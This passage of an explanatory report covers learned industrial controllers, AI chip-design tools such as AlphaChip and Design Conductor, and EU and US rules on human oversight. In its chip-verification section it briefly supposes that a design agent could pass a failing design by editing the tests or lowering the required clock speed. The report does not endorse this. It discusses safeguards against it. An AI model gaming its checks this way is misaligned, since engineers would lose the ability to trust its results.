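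The building's operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could act. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the learned controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted settings. It sometimes found none because the limits contradicted each other. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they had never had to list them all in advance.

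*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this trial as reinforcement learning in the field, but does not classify Google's data centres that way without a public first-hand source showing that they use reinforcement learning and not predictive control, in which software uses a model to plan ahead. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked for Google, say their core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. That is reasonable evidence of reinforcement learning, but a controller that predicts fifteen minutes ahead and picks the best option is not very different from predictive control with a learned model, and with either method no engineer wrote down which settings to use.

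### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning controllers were running a gas-cleaning unit at a larger plant in Fadhili, Saudi Arabia, for the oil company Aramco. The unit uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. First results showed 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions by operators. Operators still intervened, but the announcement gives no count. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

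Results from outside the companies are less flattering. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a trial in the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The controller learned in a simulation, then ran two gas-fired generators that also supply heat, a boiler and a heat store. The comparison was with the factory's ordinary rules:

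| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in water temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller performed better on all four measures over 90 simulated days, but only on CO₂ over three days of real operation, when the water was noticeably too cool. The real test was short and the runs began from different conditions, but the simulation clearly overstated the controller's performance, even though the researchers had adjusted it to match measurements from the factory.

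The controller also left the second generator off throughout and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. This kept the network stable but missed the chance to generate electricity when prices were high. Lademann and colleagues blame the lack of price and demand forecasts, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor γ that gave later rewards too little weight. The controller acted every three minutes, or 480 times a day, so if γ were 0.99, a euro saved a day later would count for less than one cent.

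Such real-world trials are still rare in industrial energy systems, and most studies stop at simulation. One cautious alternative is to learn the settings but leave control to a conventional controller. In a simulation of an industrial process, Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to find good operating settings and then gave them to an ordinary PID controller, which runs on a formula engineers can read. According to Gu, the combination performed as well as the best learned controller and was as reliable as a conventional one.

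### Empty floors and unwritten policies

FANUC's machine tools can run unattended through a weekend, following programs in which people specified each cut. At Yokkaichi, operators watched the column throughout while a learned policy, not one written by people, set its valves. The number of people present is therefore a poor guide to where a machine's behaviour comes from, and the five questions distinguish the cases better.

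People set the goal in all these systems. FANUC's engineers specify the part, Xiaomi's specify the phone, and the designers of a learned controller specify its reward and limits. All the systems are therefore automated by ISO/IEC's definition. But Yokogawa calls its product "autonomous control AI", which it defines as AI that independently works out the best control method and can, to a certain extent, handle new situations. This is close to what Hager and colleagues mean by autonomy, and the controller's handling of the weather at Yokkaichi gives the company some basis for the claim.

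Fixed programs and learned controllers differ most in how much people fixed beforehand. If a cutter wears down, a machine tool's program will still send it along the same path until monitoring software or a person intervenes. The Yokkaichi policy came from training, but by the test in *Discovering Agents* it may be no more of an agent than the machine tool. If a repair crew reversed the action of one valve, the policy would go on as before until engineers trained a new one.

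The controller in Luo and colleagues' trial could pass that test without an engineer, since it retrained every day on the results of its own actions, but it would be slow. A day adds 288 examples to the roughly 10,000 that a month provides, so the old pattern would outweigh the new one for some time, and the safeguards might well have returned control to the rules first. The controller did make a smaller adjustment of this kind when a chiller's thermometer read 2 degrees too high, learning to request water at 47°F to get 45°F.

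A learned controller's task is also narrower than the word "plant" suggests. The one at Yokkaichi only sets two valves on the column, though it does so in conditions that change with the weather. Xiaomi's factory does many more kinds of work, but its designers have removed most of the variety from each task, so a robot handles the same part in the same position every few seconds.

Whether people can correct the machine in time depends partly on what they can fall back on. Google's staff and the operators of the two commercial buildings could return to rules that had worked before. Yokkaichi's staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for these two valves that meant setting them by hand, because the older automation had failed. The safeguard therefore relies on a skill that operators no longer practise every day, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Operators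 can at least see the liquid level, and the interlocks don't depend on their judgement.

Without people, FANUC's machines would stop when they ran out of metal or sharp cutters, and Xiaomi's would stop when they ran out of components. The learned controllers would keep choosing settings while their computers ran, but sensors would drift and heat exchangers would clog. People had to clean the pipes in Luo and colleagues' system, although its controller could learn to allow for a faulty thermometer.

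## Chip design tools

Chip design produces a computer file, so software can work on it for days without materials, whereas FANUC's machines stop when they run out of metal. Mistakes become expensive only when a factory uses the file. *Design Conductor* (2026), by Krishna, Krishna and Chin of Verkor, a developer of chip-design agents, estimates that an advanced chip costs over $400 million to bring to market and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. More than half of the spending often goes on verification, or checking that the design does what it should.

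### From code to factory

A chip design passes through roughly these steps:

1. Architects decide what the chip will do and divide it into blocks. Engineers describe each block in code that specifies how data moves between storage elements at every tick of the chip's clock. They call this description RTL, short for register transfer level.
2. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
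3. Floorplanning fixes the positions of the large components, called macros, which are mostly memories. Placement then arranges the small gates, called standard cells, in the remaining space.
4. Routing draws the wires in several layers of metal, after other software has laid out the networks that distribute power and the clock signal.
5. Verification runs alongside all these steps and compares the design with its specification.
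6. Sign-off is the last round of checks on timing, power and the factory's manufacturing rules. If the design passes, the company sends the file to the factory, which engineers call tape-out.

Synthesis, cell placement and routing have been automatic for decades because chips have too many cells for anyone to do this work by hand. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) uses a public test design with about 2.5 million standard cells. A person placing one cell every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost 870 working days, and would have to start again whenever an engineer changed the code.

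The same design has only 324 macros, so people could still arrange those themselves, but the work was slow. According to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), a designer might wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate one arrangement, then adjust it and wait again.

### A toy layout

A placement tool needs a score to compare layouts. Most scores start with the length of wire, since long wires use more power and slow the signals down. The exact routes are unknown at this stage, so the tool estimates each connection from the smallest rectangle that contains all its ends:

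$$L = (x_{max} - x_{min}) + (y_{max} - y_{min})$$

For a connection with ends at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

In a one-row example, a memory sits at position 0, an output pin sits at position 8, and a gate between them has three wires to the memory and one to the pin. Placing the gate next to the memory minimizes the total wire length, but that area is already crowded. The score is the wire length plus three times the crowding, which is the number of components beyond what the area can hold. A signal must also travel from the memory through the gate to the pin within one clock tick. The delay in a plain wire grows roughly with the square of its length, so the last column adds the squares of the two distances.

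| Gate's position | Wire length | Crowding | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 19 | 50 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 40 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 32 |

Position 1 is best on wire length alone, but position 2 has the best score. If the clock allows a delay of at most 36, only position 4 works, but the tool does not account for this because its score leaves out timing. An engineer could add timing to the score, or raise the weight on crowding from 3 to 5, which happens to give position 4 the best score.

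A tool cannot list every layout of millions of cells. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes instead. It keeps every improvement and accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. Moving the gate from position 2 to position 4 worsens the score by 1, so the tool accepts this move 37 percent of the time when T is 1 and less than 1 percent when T is 0.2. T starts high so that the tool can escape from a poor arrangement, and then falls. According to *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), annealing dominated until the mid-1990s. Later, methods that solve equations to move all the components at once overtook it on large designs.

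### Google's AlphaChip

Google's researchers applied reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Yokkaichi controller, to the macros that people were still arranging. The learned policy of Mirhoseini and colleagues puts one macro at a time on a grid. Once all the macros are down, an older method positions clusters of standard cells as if springs connected them. Only then does the policy get a reward:

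$$R = -(\text{wire length} + 0.01 \times \text{congestion} + 0.01 \times \text{density})$$

Congestion measures the demand for wiring space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. Timing is missing, as in the toy layout.

The team first trained the policy on 20 blocks for 48 hours so that it could apply that experience to new blocks. The policy then needed up to six hours for each new block. The team claimed in *Nature* that the layouts were superior or comparable to human ones "in all key metrics", and that Google had used them in its TPU, a chip for running AI.

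The paper's results are more mixed than that phrase suggests. On each of five TPU blocks, the worst single timing violation was smaller than in the human layout. But the sum of all timing violations was larger on three of the five, and the wires were longer on two.

Google kept those blocks secret, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison. Markov, a specialist in placement, objected that five blocks were too few for such noisy measurements and that the six-hour figure excluded 48 hours of training. He also thought that placing macros one by one on a coarse grid put the method at a disadvantage, since annealing can go back and swap them. In 2022 a second group at Google wrote a paper reporting that well-implemented annealing did better, but the company declined to publish it.

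A researcher whom Google had fired filed a lawsuit alleging fraud. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who had their own stake in the dispute, deny any misconduct and quote a Google investigator who said the researcher had no evidence for his suspicion. They also point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google paper, which his review treats as separate evidence, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

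*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and opened an investigation. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal's conclusion that little needed correcting. Data Center Dynamics reports in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* that the expert who had praised the paper in the same issue of *Nature* had meanwhile retracted his commentary.

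The addendum described the method in more detail. Google released the weights of a trained policy at the same time and named the method AlphaChip, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Markov replied that the one additional secret block in the addendum proved nothing. Outside experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* still wanted results on public designs. The magazine asked Google for these results, but Google did not provide them.

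### What the replications found

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, first tested Google's public code in early 2023 and found it worse than simulated annealing and a commercial tool. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test skipped pre-training, which they considered the method's main advantage. They also criticised the test for using a twentieth as many processes as Google to collect experience, stopping training too early, and using older manufacturing technologies than Google's.

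The San Diego team answered most of these objections in a revised, peer-reviewed study in late 2025. They started from Google's own trained weights, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They used half as many collecting processes as the *Nature* paper, but cite Google researchers who had written that more of them only speed up training. Here are their results for a four-core processor with 220 macros, in an older 45-nanometre technology:

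| Layout by | AlphaChip's score (lower is better) | Wire (metres) | Total timing violations (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, already trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce, a free academic tool | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | none |

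The human layout had the worst score and the smallest timing violations, while the annealing layout had the best score and the largest violations. The score is therefore a poor guide to the finished chip. Across thirty AlphaChip layouts of another design, the score's rank correlation was below 0.1 with both timing measures and 0.4 with wire length, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

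Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and technology, though AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in more than half of the nine. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight. Goldie and colleagues had called an earlier comparison with commercial software unfair because the software came out years after their method. But when Cheng and colleagues tried the 2019 version of Cadence's tool on a single design, it used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip.

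These results establish that the version of AlphaChip Google released is no better than older methods on these public designs and needs far more computing, but they don't establish how it performed on Google's own blocks. Goldie and colleagues report a blind internal study from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Their licences forbid them to publish such comparisons, so this evidence cannot be checked.

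Google's use of AlphaChip in its TPUs is some evidence that the method works well enough. One generation used 10 AlphaChip layouts, the next used 15 and the one after that used 25. According to Goldie and colleagues, the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip did better on the measurements. But good results in a working chip do not show that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse.

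### Searching over settings

The commercial tools DSO.ai, which Synopsys introduced in 2020, and Cerebrus, which Cadence introduced in 2021, instead leave placement and routing to existing software and search for good settings for it. That software has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells and how much effort to spend on timing. The search tool runs the software with different settings in parallel, measures the power, speed and area of the resulting designs, and uses the results to choose which settings to try next.

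Even ten options with four values each give 1,048,576 combinations. If each run took twelve hours, trying them all one after another would take more than 1,400 years. An experienced engineer tries a few dozen that seem promising, and the search tool can try more, for as long as the company pays for the computers and licences. The tool does not change what the chip does or the weights the engineers gave to power, speed and area.

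Independent measurements of these products are hard to find, partly because vendors long prohibited customers from publishing comparisons. Cadence and Synopsys have relaxed some of their rules since 2022, which allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish the scripts they used. But they did not benchmark the commercial software, so their study gives no evidence on whether DSO.ai or Cerebrus is worth the money.

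### Agents that write and repair designs

Since 2025, language-model agents have taken on the earlier steps, where engineers used to write the code. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor, along with the manuals, free layout software and a simulator that shows how a correct processor of this type behaves. Twelve hours later, the agent had produced a complete layout.

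The agent wrote a proposal, reviewed it, and coded and tested each part. It then ran programs on the whole design and compared every result with the simulator's. In one test, the processor wrote a number to the wrong register. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table, traced them backwards and found the cause: after jumping to another part of the program, the processor still ran an instruction it had already fetched. The agent proposed and made a fix, then repeated the test.

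The finished design ran at 1.48 gigahertz, against a target of 1.6, and was about as fast as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. Its performance was simulated with an academic version of 7-nanometre technology, so no factory could build the layout as it stood. The agent sometimes produced a much slower processor when the description left out a limit on clock ticks per instruction. It also once wrongly reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, and changed course only after seeing the timing report. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects still had to guide the agent.

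Two months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin reported faster progress than that conclusion might suggest. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a version of the system with newer models that designed an accelerator for language models in 80 hours. The system started from a research paper, existing software and about a page of instructions, and wrote its own specification. The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units and was laid out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

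The agent tested it with data from all 36 layers of a small language model, but only on texts of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), because Verkor had too few servers for longer ones. The instructions told the agent not to handle any errors, so it skipped a tedious part of real chip design. Human review had become the main bottleneck, and the team's only remedy was to have designers think through the constraints before the agent started.

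Both reports come from the company that sells the agent, but academic work describes a similar division of work between engineers and agents. The agent in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) still relied on engineers for guidance, especially during debugging and synthesis. By October 2026, the agents in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) were writing, optimising and checking processors themselves. The record lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and 4 runs on a physical board. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

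*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) extends this to analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and have been harder to design automatically. Its general-purpose coding agents write programs that generate a layout, check the result and repeat tens or hundreds of times. People supply the specification and acceptance criteria, and look at the layout at agreed milestones.

These are demonstrations, so they reveal less about how often agents fail. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 tasks in physical design, the steps from netlist to finished layout. It found a substantial gap between the models' understanding of the concepts and their ability to do the work with real tools. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap.

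The established vendors now sell agents too, and describe their autonomy in levels. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) reports that Cadence claims a "bounded Level 5 in one domain", where Level 5 means going from specification to verification with minimal human intervention. Synopsys also claims Level 5 abilities, but insists that engineers must always be in the loop. A product whose users approve its work belongs at Level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, where the user of a Level 5 agent only observes.

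The vendors' figures for speed are also hard to compare. Synopsys claims that adding agents to its software makes validating code up to 50 times faster, while Fujitsu, a customer, reports a gain of 10 to 30 percent in writing the code. These figures can both be true because they measure different tasks. Tom's Hardware found that all the published gains came from the vendors or their customers.

Gains are also harder to achieve after the code is finished. A simulation can quickly give an agent a pass or fail, but a layout tool may take hours or days to return one result, which may improve timing but increase power use. Synopsys's newest agents cover these steps through to sign-off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. The company plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026 and leaves the approval checkpoints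 to people.

### Checking the chip instead of the designer

An engineer can approve a processor designed by an agent without having watched the agent work for twelve hours. The design can wait while other software tests it, and a bad design wastes only the computing used to produce it. Overseeing the result therefore suits chip design far better than it would suit a power grid, where a bad decision affects customers immediately.

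The protection that design checks offer depends on what each one can establish. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, distinguishes several kinds of evidence. A simulation shows how the design behaved on the inputs tested. A formal proof covers every input, but only for the property specified and under stated assumptions. An equivalence check can show that two versions of a circuit behave alike, even if both are wrong. Layout analysis can confirm that signals arrive in time, but not that they are correct.

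One of Design Conductor's smaller projects shows how little simulation covers. The agent designed a circuit that adds or subtracts two 32-bit numbers and tested it on 918,000 cases. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, so even for addition alone the tests covered roughly one in 20 trillion. Testing all of them at a billion a second would take 585 years. The agent included cases that often cause trouble, which is much better than choosing only at random, but a rare error could still remain.

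More serious problems arise when the same agent writes the design and the tests. If it misreads the specification, it can make the same mistake in both, and the design will pass. Wang's example is an instruction to "preserve throughput", which might refer to a steady stream of data or to an average over bursts. An agent could also make a failing design pass by changing the test, or remove a timing violation by lowering the required clock speed.

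Wang proposes that agents should be able to read test results but not change the acceptance criteria. Correcting a wrong criterion should require separate approval. Krishna and colleagues partly did this by comparing their processor with an existing simulator, although their agent built the test that made the comparison. The same principle applies to AlphaChip, whose policy optimised a score while engineers judged its layouts by measurements from separate software.

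Human teams do not pass these checks reliably either. Wang cites a 2024 survey in which companies reported that only 14 percent of their chip projects succeeded with the first manufactured version. A vendor sponsored the survey and the results were self-reported, but the figure suggests that many faults survive verification and sign-off. Engineers then have to find the fault in a physical chip and pay for another round of manufacture, whether an agent or a person made the mistake.

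Chip engineers have more time and better instruments than Bainbridge's operators, but they still have to trust the checking software because they cannot check millions of gates themselves. An engineer who approves a long series of passing reports may stop asking whether the tests were the right ones.

### AI that designs the chips that run AI

Mirhoseini and colleagues expected AI-designed hardware to speed up AI, creating a "symbiotic relationship" between the two. Parts of that loop exist. Google DeepMind used AlphaChip layouts in TPUs, and TPUs run its Gemini language models. Language models also drive chip design agents such as Design Conductor, and one of its projects was hardware for running language models.

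These parts do not yet form a self-sustaining loop. AlphaChip arranged components, which is a minority of the steps from an idea to a working TPU, and Google has published the reduction in wire length but not how much sooner any model finished training as a result. Design Conductor's accelerator existed only as simulations and a layout when Verkor described it. A self-sustaining loop would require someone to manufacture such a chip in quantity, install it, and use it to train a model that designs better chips than the previous model did.

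Speeding up design also has a limited effect on the whole cycle, because chips must still be manufactured and tested. Krishna and colleagues predict that agents will cut the time for the most complex designs from 18–36 months to 3–6. Suppose design takes 24 months, and manufacturing and testing take another 6. If agents cut design to 4 months, the cycle falls from 30 months to 10, so design becomes six times faster but the whole cycle only three times faster. Even if design took no time, the cycle would still last 6 months. Better software can improve AI much faster without new chips, so designing better chips is probably not the quickest way for AI to improve itself.

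The remaining links are mostly physical or financial. A company has to decide that a chip is worth spending tens of millions of dollars to manufacture. The chip plant needs materials and maintenance, as other factories do, and people have to build the data centre and connect it to power. Agents could do more of the planning, but they would still depend on people to carry out the plans.

### Free to search, but not to build

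People set the goal for every tool here, usually as a score or a specification, so all of them are automated by ISO/IEC's definition. Some goals are much more detailed than others. A placement tool receives exact weights. Design Conductor 2.0 received a request for an accelerator and had to work out much of the specification itself, although it could not decide to design a different product. Its makers found some of its choices too ambitious, such as the clock speed.

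The tools also differ in how much of their behaviour people fixed in advance. Engineers wrote the rules of simulated annealing but not the layouts it finds. Nobody wrote AlphaChip's policy directly, and an agent can go further by rewriting the circuit or changing its plan. Such an agent might pass the test in *Discovering Agents* within a single project. If adding a pipeline stage (which splits work into shorter steps) began to make its circuits slower, the agent could see this in the timing reports and try another approach. A conventional placement tool would keep using its old model of wire delay until an engineer updated it, even if the factory's wires had become slower.

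A placement tool can handle an enormous number of layouts, but it can only move and turn components. The agents face a wider range of situations, from reading a research paper to debugging arithmetic. They come close to what Hager and colleagues call autonomy when they reach a working design that nobody planned for them. So far the public evidence for this is mainly processors and accelerators run in simulation or on FPGAs, and none of the reports covers an agent's design through commercial manufacture and years of use.

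People have ample time to reject a chip design, since nothing is made until someone sends it to a factory, but deciding whether to trust the design is hard. Agents can produce designs faster than engineers can review them, so a company under pressure may review them less.

Without people, the software could keep running for as long as its computers and licences lasted. Krishna and colleagues say Design Conductor can run indefinitely, and they stopped it after it had used a set amount of computing. Otherwise it would have kept revising its processor design, but nobody would have ordered the chip from a factory.

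## What the law and official rules require of the people in charge

Chip companies decide for themselves how closely engineers review an agent's design. Where a failure could hurt people, governments have begun to set rules on who must supervise the machine. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and will take full effect in 2028. These rules cover only AI systems, so a company first has to work out whether its software counts as an AI system.

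### The EU's definition of AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may or may not keep learning once in use. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

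The EU requires far less independence than ISO/IEC's definition, under which a system must be able to change its own goal or domain of use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program is independent enough if a person types in the inputs and it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A home thermostat easily meets this standard, and a spreadsheet arguably does too.

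Inference does most of the excluding. The guidelines accept two kinds of technique: machine learning, and methods that reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded. They then leave out four kinds of software:

- programs that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling;
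- classical heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, as in a conventional chess program;
- simple prediction, which does no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

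### A dispatch optimiser, a reorder formula and a learned controller

It is unclear whether dispatch software like PJM's would count as AI if a European grid operator ran it. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, and the software works out outputs that nobody wrote down. But recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone defined, and this exclusion may apply because engineers wrote every equation in the software.

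Dispatch software is probably not AI under the Act, although the exclusion for optimisation doesn't quite settle the matter. The exclusion covers software that improves or speeds up established methods, but not the methods themselves. Still, it would be odd to exclude an add-on that speeds up an old calculation but not the calculation itself. The guidelines also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and dispatch optimisers have a long history.

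It is less clear whether software counts as AI when it uses a learned forecast. The Commission's examples of excluded software include a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, with results similar to those of established methods. Grid software that predicts demand with machine learning and then allocates generation looks similar. But the guidelines also describe a system that estimates energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and people's habits, and they count it as AI. The difference seems to depend on how far the learned model outperforms older ones, so a forecasting program could come to count as AI if it improves.

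The reorder formula is easier to classify. It is not AI, even if it sends orders to suppliers without a buyer's approval. The guidelines give predicting a store's daily sales from an average as an example of simple prediction, and the rest of the formula is arithmetic. Alibaba's learned policy sends the same kind of order but would count as AI, because a neural network learned from data how to set the target.

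A learned controller such as the one at Yokkaichi also qualifies. The guidelines list reinforcement learning as an AI technique and give the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. The controller doesn't have to keep learning while it runs the column, because inference during the building phase is enough.

Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mainly on how engineers built it, even though the definition mentions autonomy. The protection relays in the Iberian blackout acted without human approval, but they don't count as AI because they followed fixed thresholds. A neural network does count, even if it only suggests an order to a buyer.

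### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The EU AI Act leaves most AI systems unregulated. It requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems used as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm or damage. A tool that only improves efficiency or cuts costs does not qualify. The organisation using the system must also be officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same software can be high-risk at one company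 and unregulated at another.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, classifies these AI systems for electricity:

| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Guards the perimeter of a site with cameras, radar or drones | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
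| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for example every 15 minutes | No |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. The Commission excludes one because it only enriches an operator's decision, but the other also supports an operator's decision. Presumably the difference is how critical the decision is. If so, a company would have to know what its operators do with each alarm before it could classify the software.

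The Commission's reasoning on imbalance forecasts is weaker. It accepts that a faulty forecast could lead to poor dispatch, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but excludes the system because it considers the link to harm indirect. The link is more direct if the forecast goes straight into the dispatch software.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, supports the narrow reading in part. It defines a component as having a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to its preamble, this excludes AI meant solely for optimisation, automation or convenience. But the definition also covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever its purpose. A dispatch program is meant to minimise cost, but its failure on a freezing evening could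 endanger people who depend on electric heating. If such a program counted as AI, a court might well disagree with the Commission's draft.

Most of the learned controllers now used in industry would probably fall outside the category. Google's cooling software saves energy while a local control system enforces its own limits, and separate interlocks protect the column at Yokkaichi. Chemical plants are not on the list of infrastructure either. AI in machinery will come under separate rules, because the amendment requires the Commission to add comparable safety requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

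A better candidate is a learned model that switches reactors to hold down the grid's voltage, which would directly protect the grid. Spanish staff did this job by hand on the day of the blackout. If engineers used a fixed threshold instead, the device would not be AI and the Act would require no oversight of it, although a wrong threshold could do as much damage as a badly trained network.

### What the overseers must be able to do

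The maker of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a reprint of the duty as it stood in July 2026, lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
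3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must, in turn, choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, and give them authority and support.

These rules do not require a person to approve each decision. The only exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, though this requirement has exceptions for police and border control. A controller at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which acts first and then informs the person, could comply with Article 14 if a qualified person could follow what it was doing and stop it.

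The requirement to halt in a safe state is harder to meet for infrastructure than for a robot arm, which can usually just stop moving. A power grid has to keep running, and if the controller at Yokkaichi stops, somebody has to set the valves by hand. The safety of a stop button for infrastructure therefore depends on what takes over afterwards.

Automation bias is even harder to legislate for. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on the makers of AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the maker can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many alarms one person handles in an hour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still difficult to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers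 recognise their own bias. It is easier for an inspector to check that a stop button exists than to check that the person beside it would know when to press it.

### Why the duty does not apply yet

The amendment postponed the start of the oversight duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

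A maker that has lawfully sold or installed one unit of a system before the deadline can keep supplying the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private grid company that installs a system in November 2027 has no such date and could run it for years without being subject to the oversight duty. It's unclear how this applies to software like Alibaba's, which the company aims to retrain every six weeks, because retraining can change every decision without changing the architecture.

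The amendment also softened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### American rules for grids and AI

The United States has no comparable general law on AI, but it has long regulated the people in grid control rooms. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid. One requires grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Another requires transmission operators to keep their area reliable by acting directly or by giving instructions to other companies. Those companies must obey unless following the instruction is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal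 limits.

These standards apply whatever software the control room uses, so they cover the people who run a dispatch optimiser, which probably falls outside the EU definition. They also make clear who has the authority to act. But a certificate does not show how carefully its holder checks a particular solution before approving it.

A 2025 Montana law requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but it doesn't require a person to approve the system's decisions. Most of the law limits the government's power to restrict private computing. In December 2025, US cybersecurity agencies and their counterparts in several allied countries jointly published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control. It recommends that people remain responsible for safety and that operators have a fallback if the AI fails.

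### What regulators and utilities know about their AI

New York's regulator is first trying to find out what AI its utilities use. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies for managing it. The commission is concerned about risks including invented output, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and plans to compare the companies' procedures with accepted frameworks for managing AI. The order only opens an inquiry, although the headline of Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. It is evidence that the regulator did not fully know how utilities were using AI, but not that supervision at the utilities had failed.

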